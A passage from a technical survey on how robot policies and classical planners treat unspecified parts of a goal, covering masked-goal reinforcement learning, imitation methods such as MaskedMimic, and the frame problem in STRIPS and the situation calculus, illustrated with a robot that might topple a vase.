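5. Apply the success test c to decide whether the step reached the goal set.
6. Update the network in whatever way the chosen learning algorithm normally would.

The fillers are learned. As in Eppe and colleagues' work, zeros did worse, and so did random values. The network also receives the complete, unmasked current state, so a robot trained this way could see the vase, but the success test would give it no incentive to control where the vase ends up.

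Vélez García and colleagues tried the method with four existing learning algorithms and with GCDL, a simple distance learner of their own. One of the five, GCBC, imitates the recordings and uses no reward, so the query changes only its input, as in the masked imitation covered in the next section. The other four use the success test or some other measure of how easily the robot can reach a goal, but their policies also favour recorded actions. When the test leaves an entry free, the recordings can still determine what happens to it. If the recorded robots always steered round the vase, the trained one probably will too, unless a route through it scores better.

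### What full-state goals cost

The tests used simulated robots and state vectors. In five tasks with cubes, drawers and buttons, average success across all learners rose from 24.5% with complete goals to 55.0% with the random queries. It reached 60.6% with goals that an engineer had trimmed in advance to the entries that the official success test checks. Two mazes with a single moving point served as a control, because their complete state is just the position that the test checks. Success in the mazes was nearly the same for all three versions (47.2%, 47.5% and 47.6%), which suggests that the gain in the other five tasks came from dropping irrelevant entries.

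The learned distance estimates in one example run also support this. As the cube approached its target, the estimate for the masked goal fell steadily, while the estimate for the complete goal stayed near its maximum because the arm and the cube's orientation still didn't match.

Not all of the 30-point gain necessarily comes from the change of goal. To save computing time, Vélez García and colleagues trained for 200,000 updates with larger batches, while the original benchmark used a million. Here are the average success rates on the five object tasks, next to the original results for complete goals:

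| Learner | Complete goal, original benchmark | Complete goal | Random queries | Goal trimmed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL (values of states) | 43% | 44% | 76% | 82% |
| GCIQL (values of actions) | 56% | 32% | 55% | 74% |
| CRL (contrastive) | 18% | 11% | 34% | 47% |
| GCBC (imitation) | 4% | 11% | 39% | 45% |
| GCDL (distances) | – | 24% | 71% | 55% |

GCIQL did as well in the original training with complete goals as in the shorter training with queries, so part of its apparent gain may only reflect a weak baseline. GCIVL, CRL and GCBC did better with queries than even in their original training. The results therefore still support the claim that complete goals are too strict, but the average improvement probably overstates the effect of that strictness.

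Masking helped less in the ant maze, even though a four-legged robot only has to reach a position there, so just two of its 29 state entries matter. Success fell from 82% to 54% for GCIVL and from 61% to 30% for GCIQL, barely changed for GCDL (95% to 93%), and rose for CRL (21% to 28%) and GCBC (18% to 44%).

One possible cause is the choice of queries. The shortest stretch that training could pick covers about four entries, so the policy rarely practised a goal with only the two coordinates. Queries matched to meaningful groups, such as position or joint angles, did better with all five learners, which fits this explanation. But random queries worked very well on the single-cube tasks, which have a similar mismatch, with three relevant entries out of 28. Vélez García and colleagues acknowledge more generally that rarely practised goals may be unreliable and that training on many kinds of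 query can cause interference.

Mazes may also be a poor place to compare goals. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, corrupted the goal information in several simulated mazes and found almost no effect on success. But describing the robot's current position to the network in more detail raised GCIVL's success in a larger ant maze from about 32% to 84%. Trimming the goal in Vélez García and colleagues' system also gives the network a separate copy of the current position, without the other 27 numbers. CRL's jump from 21% with complete goals to 94% with trimmed ones may be partly due to that copy.

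The queries' main attraction is that a user can change the goal without retraining. With a single cube and GCIQL, the same trained network took seven kinds of request:

| What counts | Policy trained on complete goals | Policy trained with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube orientation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and orientation | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a lifted cube | 65% | 99% |
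| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and orientation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, orientation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The drop for cube position and orientation together is larger than the two separate scores would suggest, probably in part because of how successes are counted. An episode succeeds if the test passes at any moment, so a cube that turns through the right angle on its way somewhere else counts as a success for orientation alone. The combined goal requires the right position and orientation at the same moment.

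Vélez García and colleagues leave images to future work. A pixel isn't an object, so they expect that a visual version would need queries over something like learned features, tracked points or separate representations of each object. Results with state vectors may not carry over either. In *OGBench*, a learner called HIQL, which sets itself intermediate goals, moved a single cube successfully in 15% of episodes when it worked from state vectors and in 89% when it worked from camera images, although both kinds of goal were complete. (The benchmark makes the arm transparent in its images, which may have removed some of the irrelevant detail.)

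### When other rewards fill the gap

Real controllers usually have many reward terms besides the goal. *FORGE* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a humanoid robot to follow four kinds of command, which an operator can use in any combination: how fast to walk, where to put its feet, where to hold its wrists and how hard to press with them. The commands are numbers rather than images, but an unused command raises the same question as a masked region of a goal image.

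During training, the system picks a random combination of active commands and gives the policy a mask that shows which ones are active. For each inactive command, it replaces its entries in the policy's input with null values and removes the matching terms from the reward. Xing and colleagues do both so that an old target can't compete with the current task. If the system blanked the wrist target but kept the wrist reward, the robot would lose reward for missing a target it couldn't see.

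They compared this with a version without masking, in 20 simulated runs each. With masking, the average wrist error fell from 11.5 to 7.9 centimetres, the foot placement error from 18.2 to 16.7 centimetres, and the walking speed error from 0.194 to 0.162 metres per second. The robot also kept going for 19.5 seconds out of a possible 20, up from 15.7. The comparison doesn't show how much the input and reward changes each contributed, because it switches them on and off together.

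Removing the wrist term frees the wrists from the command, but Xing and colleagues keep other terms that reward an upright body and penalize jerky actions and slipping feet. Training therefore favours arm positions that help the robot balance and move smoothly. None of the listed terms concerns nearby objects, so the reward favours gentle swings of an uncommanded arm but does not penalize hitting a vase. Protecting the vase would require another term, such as one of the penalties for change that a later section examines.

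## How do policies that learn from demonstrations fill in the hidden part?

A policy can also learn by imitation, without a success test or a goal cost. The training program gives a network a recorded state and a goal, and adjusts the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's action. Whether the robot moves a masked vase therefore depends on what people did with vases in the recordings.

### Averaging over the hidden outcomes

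Write v for the visible part of the goal, m·g, and h for the hidden part, (1 − m)·g. The training program picks a moment from a recording, takes a later state of the same recording as the complete goal, as in hindsight relabelling, and hides a random part of it. The network receives the current state s, the visible part v and the mask m, and has to predict the recorded action a. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible prediction is

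π(a | s, v, m) = Σ_h p(h | s, v) · p(a | s, v, h)

The factor p(a | s, v, h) is how often demonstrators took action a in state s when the recording went on to reach the complete goal, v and h together. The factor p(h | s, v) is how often the hidden part turned out to be h, given the current state and the visible part. Because the network isn't given h, it learns the average of the demonstrators' actions over all hidden outcomes, weighted by p(h | s, v). This applies the fill-in reading to actions instead of end states.

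The formula assumes that the program chooses masks independently of what happened in the recording. If an engineer hid the vase only in recordings where nobody touched it, the vase would never move in the training examples where it was hidden, and the network would learn by imitation to leave hidden parts of the scene unchanged. So the choice of which goals to mask in training can matter as much as the masking method.

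### Ninety vases left alone and ten cleared away

Suppose 100 people are recorded using the robot to put the mug on the tray, each starting with the mug to the gripper's left and the vase to its right. Ninety leave the vase alone, and the gripper first moves 5 centimetres left. The other ten clear the vase into the far corner before moving the mug, and the gripper first moves 5 centimetres right. The user now gives the robot a goal image that shows the mug on the tray and hides everything else.

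A policy that samples its actions moves the gripper to the right in about one run out of ten. That puts the gripper where only the clearing recordings went, so the weight of "vase in the corner" rises from 10% to nearly 100%, and the policy goes on to clear the vase. The user can't tell from the goal image why this happens in some runs and not in others.

A policy trained to minimise squared error outputs the mean action instead, which is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 centimetres to the left. The ten minority recordings only shorten the robot's first step by 1 centimetre. After that step, the robot mostly follows the other ninety recordings and leaves the vase alone every time.

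The policy could instead learn from undirected play, in which people move things about with no task in mind. Suppose that, in the play recordings where the mug ended up on the tray, people left the vase where it was in 30 of every 100 and moved it first in the other 70, again starting with 5 centimetres to the right.

| Training data | Sampling policy moves the vase in | First step of the mean policy | Mean policy heads for |
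|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (90 left it, 10 moved it) | 10% of runs | 4 cm left | the mug |
| Play (30 left it, 70 moved it) | 70% of runs | 2 cm right | the vase |

Both rows use the same network, goal image and mask. Sampling reproduces the proportions in the data, while averaging produces the majority behavior every time, at least in this example.

Averaging can also produce an action that nobody took. If the vase is directly between the gripper and the mug, and half the demonstrators went left around it and half went right, the mean action goes straight into the vase, while a sampling policy would go around one side.

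The user can still influence the result by showing more of the goal. Showing the vase in its current place selects the recordings that left it there, which were 90 of the 100 demonstrations but only 30 of the 100 play recordings.

The fill-in reading can also handle the earlier case in which the vase stands where the mug has to go. If all ten people cleared the vase for that reason, the current state would distinguish the two groups, and the policy would clear the vase only when it was in the way. This works only if the recordings include enough such cases and the policy's input shows where the vase is.

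### Bodies that complete their own movements

The most direct implementations of this idea control simulated human bodies. Their goals are lists of joint positions and rotations, so they provide evidence about state vectors, not camera images. *MaskedMimic* (Tessler, Guo and colleagues, 2024) first used reinforcement learning to train a controller to follow complete recorded motions. It then trained a second network to copy the controller's actions when given only a masked version of the motion. This matches the formula above almost exactly, because the controller's action depends on the complete goal and the second network receives only v.

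A user can specify any combination of the head, pelvis, hands and ankles. During training, the program picks a random subset of these and keeps it from one frame to the next with 98% probability. It sometimes hides every joint for a stretch. It also hides the written command in 80% of episodes and the target object, if there is one, in 20%.

Keeping the mask steady matters because, if it changed in every frame, a hand hidden in one frame would often be visible in the next. The network could then work out where the hand was going without learning what hands usually do. On a task where the character had to walk to a seat and sit down, success fell from 96.9% to 0% without the structured masks. That drop may have a second cause, since Tessler and colleagues say the structured masks also expose the network to goals that contain only a high-level command.

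The controller was tested on recorded motions that were not in its training data. An attempt failed if the average deviation exceeded half a metre in any frame.

| Visible parts | Success | Average error of the visible parts |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | 99.1% | 35 mm |
| Pelvis | 98.4% | 33 mm |
| Head and hands | 98.1% | 46 mm |
| Head | 97.9% | 46 mm |
| Hands | 93.4% | 70 mm |
| Feet | 91.8% | 94 mm |

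These errors cover only what the user specified. For the head-and-hands case, Tessler and colleagues also report an error of 58 millimetres over the whole body, including the hidden joints. The hidden hips and legs therefore usually ended up close to where the recorded person had put them. But a body is easy to fill in because its joints are connected, and the positions of the head and hands rule out most positions of the legs. A robot can infer much less about where a vase should be from the position of a mug.

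The controller's behavior with a chair shows the influence of the data more clearly. Once the character is within two metres of the chair, the program removes all joint targets and the written command, leaving only the chair's outline and type as the goal. The character still walks up and sits down, because people in the recordings with furniture always walked to an object and sat on it. By the same logic, a robot trained on recordings that showed vases only when people were clearing them away might clear away any vase it saw.

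Most of the recordings came from flat floors, so on rough ground the character tends to walk as usual instead of choosing safer places for its feet. The scenes also contained nothing that the character could pick up or move, so these tests can't reveal side effects on objects.

Tessler and colleagues' network can sample by drawing a short list of random numbers and turning it into actions. It keeps the same random component for a whole episode so that the movement stays consistent. For the tests, they used the average list instead of a random one, because unusual draws failed slightly more often. The network turns the average list into one movement, which need not be a blend of several, so this differs from averaging the actions. A version without sampling still sat down successfully in 93.2% of attempts, so the difference between sampling and averaging was small on this task.

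Hiding more of the goal can help. When a character had strayed more than 40 centimetres from its path, Tessler and colleagues hid the nearest targets from the model and showed it only the one 0.8 seconds ahead. They report that this kind of freedom raised success and lowered the error, but gave the user less control.

### Adding an object to the goal

In *InterPrior*, Xu and colleagues extended the approach to bodies that handle objects, again with state vectors in simulation. Their goals cover several moments within about half a second, plus one up to four seconds away. For each moment, the training program shows each body part with 10% probability and the object with 50% probability, so about five of the 52 body parts are visible on average. Hiding a part removes all its information, including its position, speed and contacts, so the network can't infer the position from the speed. The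 mask stays the same from one moment to the next with 99% probability.

They also train the network to predict the hidden entries themselves. An extra output estimates the complete goal, and a penalty applies to its errors in the hidden entries only:

L_goal = E[ ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (ŷ − y)‖² ]

Here ŷ is the predicted goal and y is the recorded goal. This explicitly trains the policy to fill in the hidden part, though only for the next time step and with a small weight.

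When the object is hidden, the network learns to move it the way people in the recordings did when they made the same visible body movements. If the goal shows a hand rising beside a box, and people who raised a hand there were usually lifting the box, the robot will probably lift it too. If the robot instead treated hidden parts of the scene as things to leave unchanged, it would keep the box on the floor.

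After imitation alone, the controller did poorly in situations that the recordings didn't cover. In one test, the humanoid started up to five metres from an object and had to lift it by half a metre. Only the object had a goal, so the goals for the whole body were hidden. The controller succeeded in 41.1% of attempts. In another test, it had to reach three randomly chosen goals in a row, and succeeded in 45.1%. A further round of reinforcement learning raised these figures to 88.6% and 68.8%. On single goals taken from the recordings, the gain was much smaller, from 89.1% to 90.0%.

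The extra training also changes what the hidden part means, because its success reward compares only the visible entries with the goal, like the don't-care test in the previous section. Xu and colleagues continue the imitation training in parallel, partly to keep the movements natural, so the final controller combines this meaning with the one from imitation. It is hard to tell from their results how much of each remains, because they measure errors only in the visible entries.

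### Legs that keep walking

If a user specifies only what the arms should do, a fill-in controller may also change how the legs move, since people often walk differently when they wave. *MaskAdapt* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this. A simulated character starts with a base motion, such as walking, and a user adds a new motion for selected body parts. The mask marks the parts to change and hides them from the base controller's view of the body, but it doesn't hide any part of a goal.

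Training has two stages. The base controller learns the original motion while the program hides up to three of five body parts, and a penalty keeps its actions close to those it would produce with the whole body visible. Park and colleagues then freeze this controller and train another network to add corrections to its actions. In the version that combines recorded motions, a separate network scores how realistic the result is. Its examples of good movement are blends in which the selected parts follow the new motion and the others follow the old one, so keeping the legs walking earns reward.

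Park and colleagues measured how evenly the character's movements covered the range of the original recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. With both legs hidden, the first-stage penalty raised the score from 0.602 to 0.905. A controller trained without masks averaged 0.912 with the full body in view.

For a more direct test, they had the arms follow movements generated from ten written prompts while the character walked. After aligning the two motions in time, they compared the body's pose with the original walk:

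| Method | Error of the arms | Deviation from the original walk |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 7.6 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Earlier method for combining motions | 6.9 cm | 7.9 cm |
| Park and colleagues | 5.5 cm | 4.7 cm |

So the uncommanded parts largely keep moving as before, and the policy has in effect learned to leave unspecified parts unchanged. "Unchanged" here refers to the pattern of movement rather than the starting state, so the legs have to keep moving. The policy learned this from examples that Park and colleagues built for the purpose, so masking alone didn't produce it.

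A controller can also preserve the robot's own legs more easily than a vase, because it drives the legs directly and can correct them at every step, while a fallen vase may be out of its reach. Even within a body, the method can fail on some combinations, such as one leg kicking while the other jumps, because a jump needs both legs.

### Filling in a robot arm's movements

*Robotic Spatiotemporal Editing* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) extends masked imitation to robot arms that work from camera images. It masks parts of the planned movement rather than parts of a goal image. The plan has seven numbers for each moment: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for its opening. A user specifies some of them, such as the position where the gripper should put down a cup, and the policy generates the rest.

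Training uses three kinds of mask. Structured masks show the policy meaningful groups of numbers, such as points, paths or orientations. Random masks show it scattered single entries. Empty masks show it nothing, so it acts on the camera images alone. The policy uses diffusion, gradually turning random numbers into a plausible movement, so it can sample one of several typical movements instead of averaging them.

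On three simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with a variety of references, against 91.7% for a similar policy that took none. Both figures average the best three results of each run. On ten longer tasks, the policy with references succeeded in 64.7% of attempts, against 60.0% for a policy without them. But the references came from successful demonstrations, so they also worked as hints. References from a user who wants something unusual would be less helpful.

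The choice of visible entries mattered more than their number. The policy succeeded in 57.0% of attempts when it saw the gripper's position at 2% of the moments, and in 91.7% when it saw the position at 50% of them. With half of all entries visible but scattered at random, it succeeded in only 71.7%, although it saw more than twice as many numbers as it did with the gripper's position at 50% of the moments.

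Li and colleagues also tried forcing the visible numbers into the movement at every diffusion step, using policies trained without masks. This reduced the error in the visible part from 0.023 to 0.014 on the three tasks, but success fell to 80.0%. Success probably fell because these policies had never learned which movements go with which references, so the generated part no longer fitted the forced part well.

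A real arm placing a cup on a plate succeeded more than 93% of the time with three or more references, but less than 30% of the time with only one, at the very end of the task. A goal image also specifies only the end, so a policy that follows one may struggle to fill in the rest, though a policy trained specifically on final goals might do better. The format also has no entries for other objects. A user can specify where the gripper should go, but not that the vase should stay put, except by describing a path around it.

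### Predicting the hidden part of a picture

*LaVA-Man* (2025) is closer to masked goal images because it hides parts of actual pictures. During training, a network receives the current image, a written instruction and a goal image with parts missing, and has to reconstruct the missing parts. This is meant to teach the network how instructions relate to changes in a scene before it learns to control a robot from a small number of demonstrations.

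For an object that the instruction doesn't mention, the current image is usually the best clue. If the vase rarely moves in the training pictures, the network can fill it in well by copying it from the current image. The fill-in reading then gives nearly the same result as the leave-unchanged reading, even though no one imposed that rule.

The difference between sampling and averaging matters for pictures too. With the ninety and ten demonstrations from before, a network that minimises squared pixel error would draw the vase at 90% strength in its old place and at 10% strength in the corner. A planner given this picture as its goal would be trying to reach an impossible scene. An image generator that samples would draw a solid vase in one place or the other, but about one picture in ten would show it in the corner, a move the user never requested.

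### When the whole goal is hidden

*NoMaD*, the navigation policy mentioned earlier, takes masking to its limit. It learns from camera images recorded by moving robots, and the training program hides the entire goal image half the time. With nothing visible, the formula becomes

π(a | s) = Σ_g p(g | s) · p(a | s, g)

which is an average over every destination that the recorded robots went on to reach from a place like this one. Suppose 60 of 100 recordings turned left at a junction and 40 turned right. A policy that samples, as NoMaD does, will then turn left about 60% of the time. The result is exploration, since the robot keeps moving along routes that robots usually take.

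Under the don't-care reading, a robot given an empty goal would already have reached it and could stand still. Under the leave-unchanged reading, the robot would have to stand still, or at least come back. NoMaD explores instead, but only because the robots in its recordings were going somewhere. If it were trained the same way on recordings of parked robots, it would learn to stay parked.

A robot working at a table would likewise respond to an empty goal image by doing whatever people usually did there. If they usually tidied up, the robot would too, even if the operator had blanked out the goal to make it wait.

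### Things the demonstrators had no reason to act on

So far, the policy could always see the vase's current state, even when the goal left it out. *TransMASK* (2026) masks the current state instead, learning to suppress features that are irrelevant to the demonstrated actions. A policy trained on a few demonstrations can pick up accidental patterns, such as reaching further left whenever the vase is on the right, and then fail when somebody moves the vase. Suppressing the vase's position removes that source of error.

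But a feature can be irrelevant to the demonstrators' actions and still matter to the user. Let f be the position of the vase and s₋ the rest of the state. The feature is irrelevant to the actions if

p(a | s₋, f) = p(a | s₋)

for every position of the vase in the recordings. Suppose the vase stood in five different places over 100 demonstrations, none of them between the mug and the tray. People then moved the mug in the same way each time, and the equation holds. Dropping f doesn't make the imitation any worse, even if every one of those people would have been upset to see the vase break. They never had to do anything to protect it.

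If somebody later puts the vase between the mug and the tray, a policy without f chooses the same action as before and the arm hits the vase, whereas the demonstrators would have gone round it. The equation held for the five recorded positions but fails for this one, and the recordings alone did not show that it would.

If f stays in the input, the policy could learn to steer round a vase from a few extra demonstrations with one in the way. Without them, it may do anything when it encounters a vase, because its training data has no examples of steering round one. The extra demonstrations would also make f relevant to the actions, so a method that selects relevant features would be more likely to keep it.

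Some of the user's preferences never show up in demonstrations. Suppose one of two identical-looking vases is an heirloom, and the demonstrators steer around both with equal care. A robot could not learn from any number of these recordings that the user would rather lose the other vase. If a crowded table leaves no path that spares both, imitation gives the robot no reason to spare the heirloom rather than the other vase.

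## What does the frame problem have to do with it?

Early robot planners are easier to inspect than learned policies because programmers wrote every goal and every effect of an action as a logical statement, such as "the mug is on the tray". These planners used statements instead of camera images or state vectors, so the evidence from them consists of definitions, proofs and counterexamples.

### Stating what stays the same

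In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up their phone number and dialling it. The proof failed because the premises didn't rule out the caller losing the telephone while looking up the number. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. The need to state what an action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes, is called the frame problem.

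McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, illustrates it with blocks that a robot can move or paint. Suppose there are three blocks, each with a position and a colour, which makes six properties. The robot can move or paint any one block, which makes six actions. Each action changes one property and leaves five alone, so a complete description needs 6 statements about change and 6 × 5 = 30 about what stays the same. Four general rules, called frame axioms, cover all thirty:

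- Moving a block doesn't change the colour of any block.
- Moving a block doesn't change the position of any other block.
- Painting a block doesn't change the position of any block.
- Painting a block doesn't change the colour of any other block.

Four rules are manageable, but the number of rules grows roughly as the number of kinds of action times the number of kinds of property. A household robot with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of property would need almost 100,000 rules.

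### Leaving something out of an action, or out of a goal

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) avoids frame axioms by assuming that an action changes only the facts listed for it. Its planner, designed for a robot that moves about and rearranges objects, gives each action an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that may stop being true. When the robot goes from place a to place b, the planner deletes "the robot is at a" and adds "the robot is at b". The boxes' positions are on neither list, so the planner leaves them unchanged.

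Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered a solution that stays within logic. It uses one rule for each property, called a successor-state axiom. For a vase, the rule might be

upright(vase, do(a, s)) ↔ a = stand_up(vase) ∨ ( upright(vase, s) ∧ a ≠ topple(vase) )

where do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a in situation s. The vase is upright afterwards if and only if the action stood it up, or it was already upright and the action didn't topple it. Any other action therefore leaves it as it was. The three blocks would need six such rules instead of 36 statements, or two if the rules apply to any block. As Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out, this solves the problem of writing the rules down, but a program may still have to work out fact by fact what survives each action.

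Goals follow a different convention. In STRIPS, a goal is a formula that the planner must be able to prove about the final state. Nilsson and Fikes translate "push a box to place b" as

(∃u)( BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b) )

which means that some object u is a box and is at b. Any box will do, and the other boxes may end up anywhere. So if a fact is missing from an action's two lists, the planner treats it as unchanged, but if it is missing from the goal, the planner treats it as free. The second convention is the don't-care reading from the mug example.

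Suppose the robot can deliver the mug with one action, *sweep*, which also topples the vase, or with two actions that move the mug around the vase. The delete list for *sweep* contains "the vase is upright", so the planner correctly predicts the fall. It also predicts that a lamp on neither list will stay put. But the goal is only "the mug is on the tray", so both plans achieve it, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan chooses *sweep*.

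The two conventions can't be swapped. If every fact missing from the goal had to stay unchanged, *sweep* would fail, and so would any plan that left the robot's arm in a new position. If every fact missing from an action's lists could change freely, the planner couldn't prove that the mug stays on the tray while the arm withdraws.

Nilsson and Fikes' planner looks for differences between the current state and the goal, then for actions that would reduce them. If the goal omits the vase, nothing in the goal directs the planner to it, just as nothing in a goal cost directs a robot to a vase with zero weight.

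### What a perfect prediction leaves open

The frame problem is about predicting what an action will leave unchanged. A masked goal raises the further question of what the robot should leave unchanged, which even a perfect world model would not settle. The model could predict that sweeping will topple a vase and that a detour around it will take five seconds longer. Two users could accept both predictions and still want different plans, for example if one is in a hurry and has a plastic vase that is unlikely to break.

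Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, make nearly the same assumption. Their planner knows the complete starting state, nothing else in the world causes change, and every action has predictable effects. They still find that the planner needs extra conditions. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. The robot could have predicted all of this, but its goal covered only the pothole.

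The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the usual solution as a default called the "common sense law of inertia", which is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule "leave hidden objects as they are unless the goal requires otherwise" has the same form, and it also avoids the need for a long list of what should stay the same.

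But a robot can check only one of these defaults by watching the table. If it wrongly predicts that the vase will stay upright, the next camera image shows the mistake, and a learning system can correct its model. If it wrongly treats the vase as expendable, the next image matches its prediction of a broken vase, so it would have to learn about the mistake from the owner.

Treating an object as free can also make predictions worse. The encyclopedia describes a shortcut called the "sleeping dog" strategy, where a robot updates only the facts that its task directly involves. A robot taking a cup out of a cupboard would update the cup's position and the cupboard's contents, but not the position of any spoon in the cup, because the goal doesn't involve a spoon. This saves computation under the don't-care reading, but it is a mistake under the leave-unchanged reading because the robot can't protect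 the spoon without predicting where it will go.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", but simple versions of the logic leave out much of what a robot does. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that their basic version can't represent continuous actions, such as pushing an object, or hidden actions by others. Learned world models can predict the effects of a push without axioms.

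### Several ways to change as little as possible

An obvious way to formalise either default is to minimise change. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) showed that this can fail even for prediction, using an example now known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. A shot from a loaded gun kills the person, and every other fact persists unless something abnormal happens to it. The logic keeps the set of abnormal events as small as possible.

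Two histories satisfy these rules:

| | Expected history | Unexpected history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormal event | the shot ends the person's life | the gun unloads during the wait |

Every history must contain at least one abnormal event, and these two contain only one each, so both are minimal. In this logic, a conclusion follows only if it holds in every minimal history. It therefore follows that the person is alive or dead, but not which.

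One repair Hanks and McDermott discuss is to assume persistence in order of time, so that abnormal events happen as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded through the wait, and the person dies. They add that this rule would be a poor guide if several years passed before the shot, because somebody might well have unloaded the gun by then. They also argue that this result depends on the rule about time, and that minimising change in general was never enough to produce it.

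Goals can have the same ambiguity. Suppose the tray has room for two objects and already holds the vase and a bowl. The goal image shows the mug on the tray and hides everything else, so the robot has to remove either the vase or the bowl. Each option moves one hidden object, so the rule "change as little as possible" allows either and guarantees only that one of the two stays.

A rule about time doesn't help here, since the robot could remove either object at the same moment. In the shooting example, knowledge of guns is enough to reject one history as a bad prediction. On the tray, the robot can bring about either outcome. A numerical penalty could break the tie, but only by ranking the vase against the bowl, and the masked image gives no basis for that ranking.

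Using one rule for both purposes would be dangerous. A planner that chose whichever prediction involved the least harm would favour the history in which the gun unloads itself and conclude that pulling the trigger is safe.

### Changes that bring others with them

Some changes follow indirectly from an action. If the robot moves a cup, the spoon in the cup moves too. Working out such consequences is the ramification problem. Nilsson and Fikes handle part of it by recording which facts depend on which. "Box 1 is next to box 2" depends on the positions of both boxes, so when the robot moves either box, the planner stops relying on that fact. Weld and Etzioni require each action's description to list everything the action affects, rather than using general rules that link facts. If the robot lifts block A off block B, for example, the description must include that the top of B is now clear.

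To make a prediction, the planner needs all of these consequences. To interpret a goal, it also needs to determine which of them the user has accepted by asking for the main change. Suppose the vase stands on the tray, 30 centimetres from the left edge of the table. The goal image shows the tray at 70 centimetres and hides everything else. If the robot moves the tray with the vase on it, the vase stays on the tray but moves 40 centimetres. If the robot then puts the vase back at 30 centimetres, the vase is in its original position but no longer on the tray. The robot can't keep the vase both on the tray and in its original position, and a goal mask that hides the vase doesn't indicate which matters.

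So the leave-unchanged reading depends on how somebody describes the scene. The encyclopedia recounts a similar point that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made about the law of inertia, using an invented property. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe, and it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged.

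Fridgeons are silly, but ordinary relations behave similarly. Moving the mug changes its distance from the vase, the lamp and every other object in the room. A robot that had to preserve every relation anybody could define could never move anything. The equation for the leave-unchanged reading avoided this problem because its state s was a list of positions, so only a change in position counted as a change.

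### Goals with other things equal

Planning researchers also asked what a goal implies about everything it omits. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) define a goal as something that is preferable when all else is equal. They include that condition because an outcome that satisfies a goal isn't always better than one that doesn't. A hungry monkey wants bananas, but it might prefer no bananas to bananas and a bad fall on a peel.

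Let γ be the goal, such as "the mug is on the tray", and let β describe everything else about the outcome. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) ≽ (¬γ, β)

for every β that can occur both with and without γ. The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as". In a strict goal, at least one of these preferences must be strict. Because β is the same on both sides, the definition never compares an outcome in which the vase is intact with one in which it is broken. This differs from the don't-care reading:

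| Outcomes compared | Under the goal test in STRIPS | Under "other things equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Mug on tray, vase intact / mug elsewhere, vase intact | only the first succeeds | first at least as good |
| Mug on tray, vase broken / mug elsewhere, vase broken | only the first succeeds | first at least as good |
| Mug on tray, vase intact / mug on tray, vase broken | both succeed | no ranking |
| Mug on tray, vase broken / mug elsewhere, vase intact | only the first succeeds | no ranking |

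In the third row, a planner that treats both outcomes as successes can break the vase to finish a second sooner. Having no ranking is different from having a tie, because the planner lacks information it needs to choose. The "other things equal" definition fits a user whether they love the vase, hate it or have never noticed it.

This definition probably describes more accurately what a user communicates by hiding part of a goal image, but it is much harder to act on. It ranks one plan above another only if both leave everything else the same, and real plans rarely do. Wellman and Doyle acknowledge that goals alone don't determine a unique choice, and that a planner also needs to know how strongly the user prefers one thing to another. They also warn that achieving a goal may not improve matters overall, because it can have bad consequences for everything else.

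Under their definition, what counts as a goal also depends on how we divide the outcome into entries. Suppose I prefer to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefer not to wear one in dry weather. If the raincoat and the rain have separate entries, "wearing a raincoat" isn't a goal, because my preference reverses in dry weather. Suppose we replace the rain entry with "raincoat and no rain" and "no raincoat and no rain". In dry weather, taking off the raincoat now changes both of these entries, so all else is never equal and the definition doesn't cover those cases. That leaves only the rainy cases, where I prefer the raincoat, so "wearing a raincoat" becomes a goal although my preferences haven't changed.

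They also show that a goal to have two things together doesn't imply a goal to have each one separately, which matters for goal images that show several things. If the visible part of an image shows a cup under a running tap, the user wants both, but presumably doesn't want the tap running before the cup is there. A robot that works through the visible parts one by one could turn on the tap first and flood the hidden part of the kitchen.

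### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

Weld and Etzioni give the planner explicit conditions instead of a complete ranking of outcomes. Let W₀ be the state when the user gives the command, Wⱼ the state after the robot's j-th action, and Wₙ the final state. Let C be a condition that can apply to many objects, such as "x is upright", and let c be C applied to one object, such as "the vase is upright".

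A plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* if, for every such c:

if c is true in W₀, then c is true in every Wⱼ

A plan satisfies *restore(C)* with respect to a goal G if, for every such c:

if c is true in W₀, then c is true in Wₙ, or G implies that c is false

The robot must observe a *dont-disturb* condition throughout the task, even if that means refusing the user's command. A *restore* condition applies only at the end, and the command takes priority if the two conflict. Neither requires the robot to fix what was already wrong, so if the vase was on its side at the start, the robot may leave it there.

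Their main example is a software agent that has to free up disk space. Under a *dont-disturb* condition, every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. When the planner considers deleting a file that has no copy, it detects the conflict before it adds the action to the plan. It can then copy the file first, look for another way to free the space, or refuse the request if there is none.

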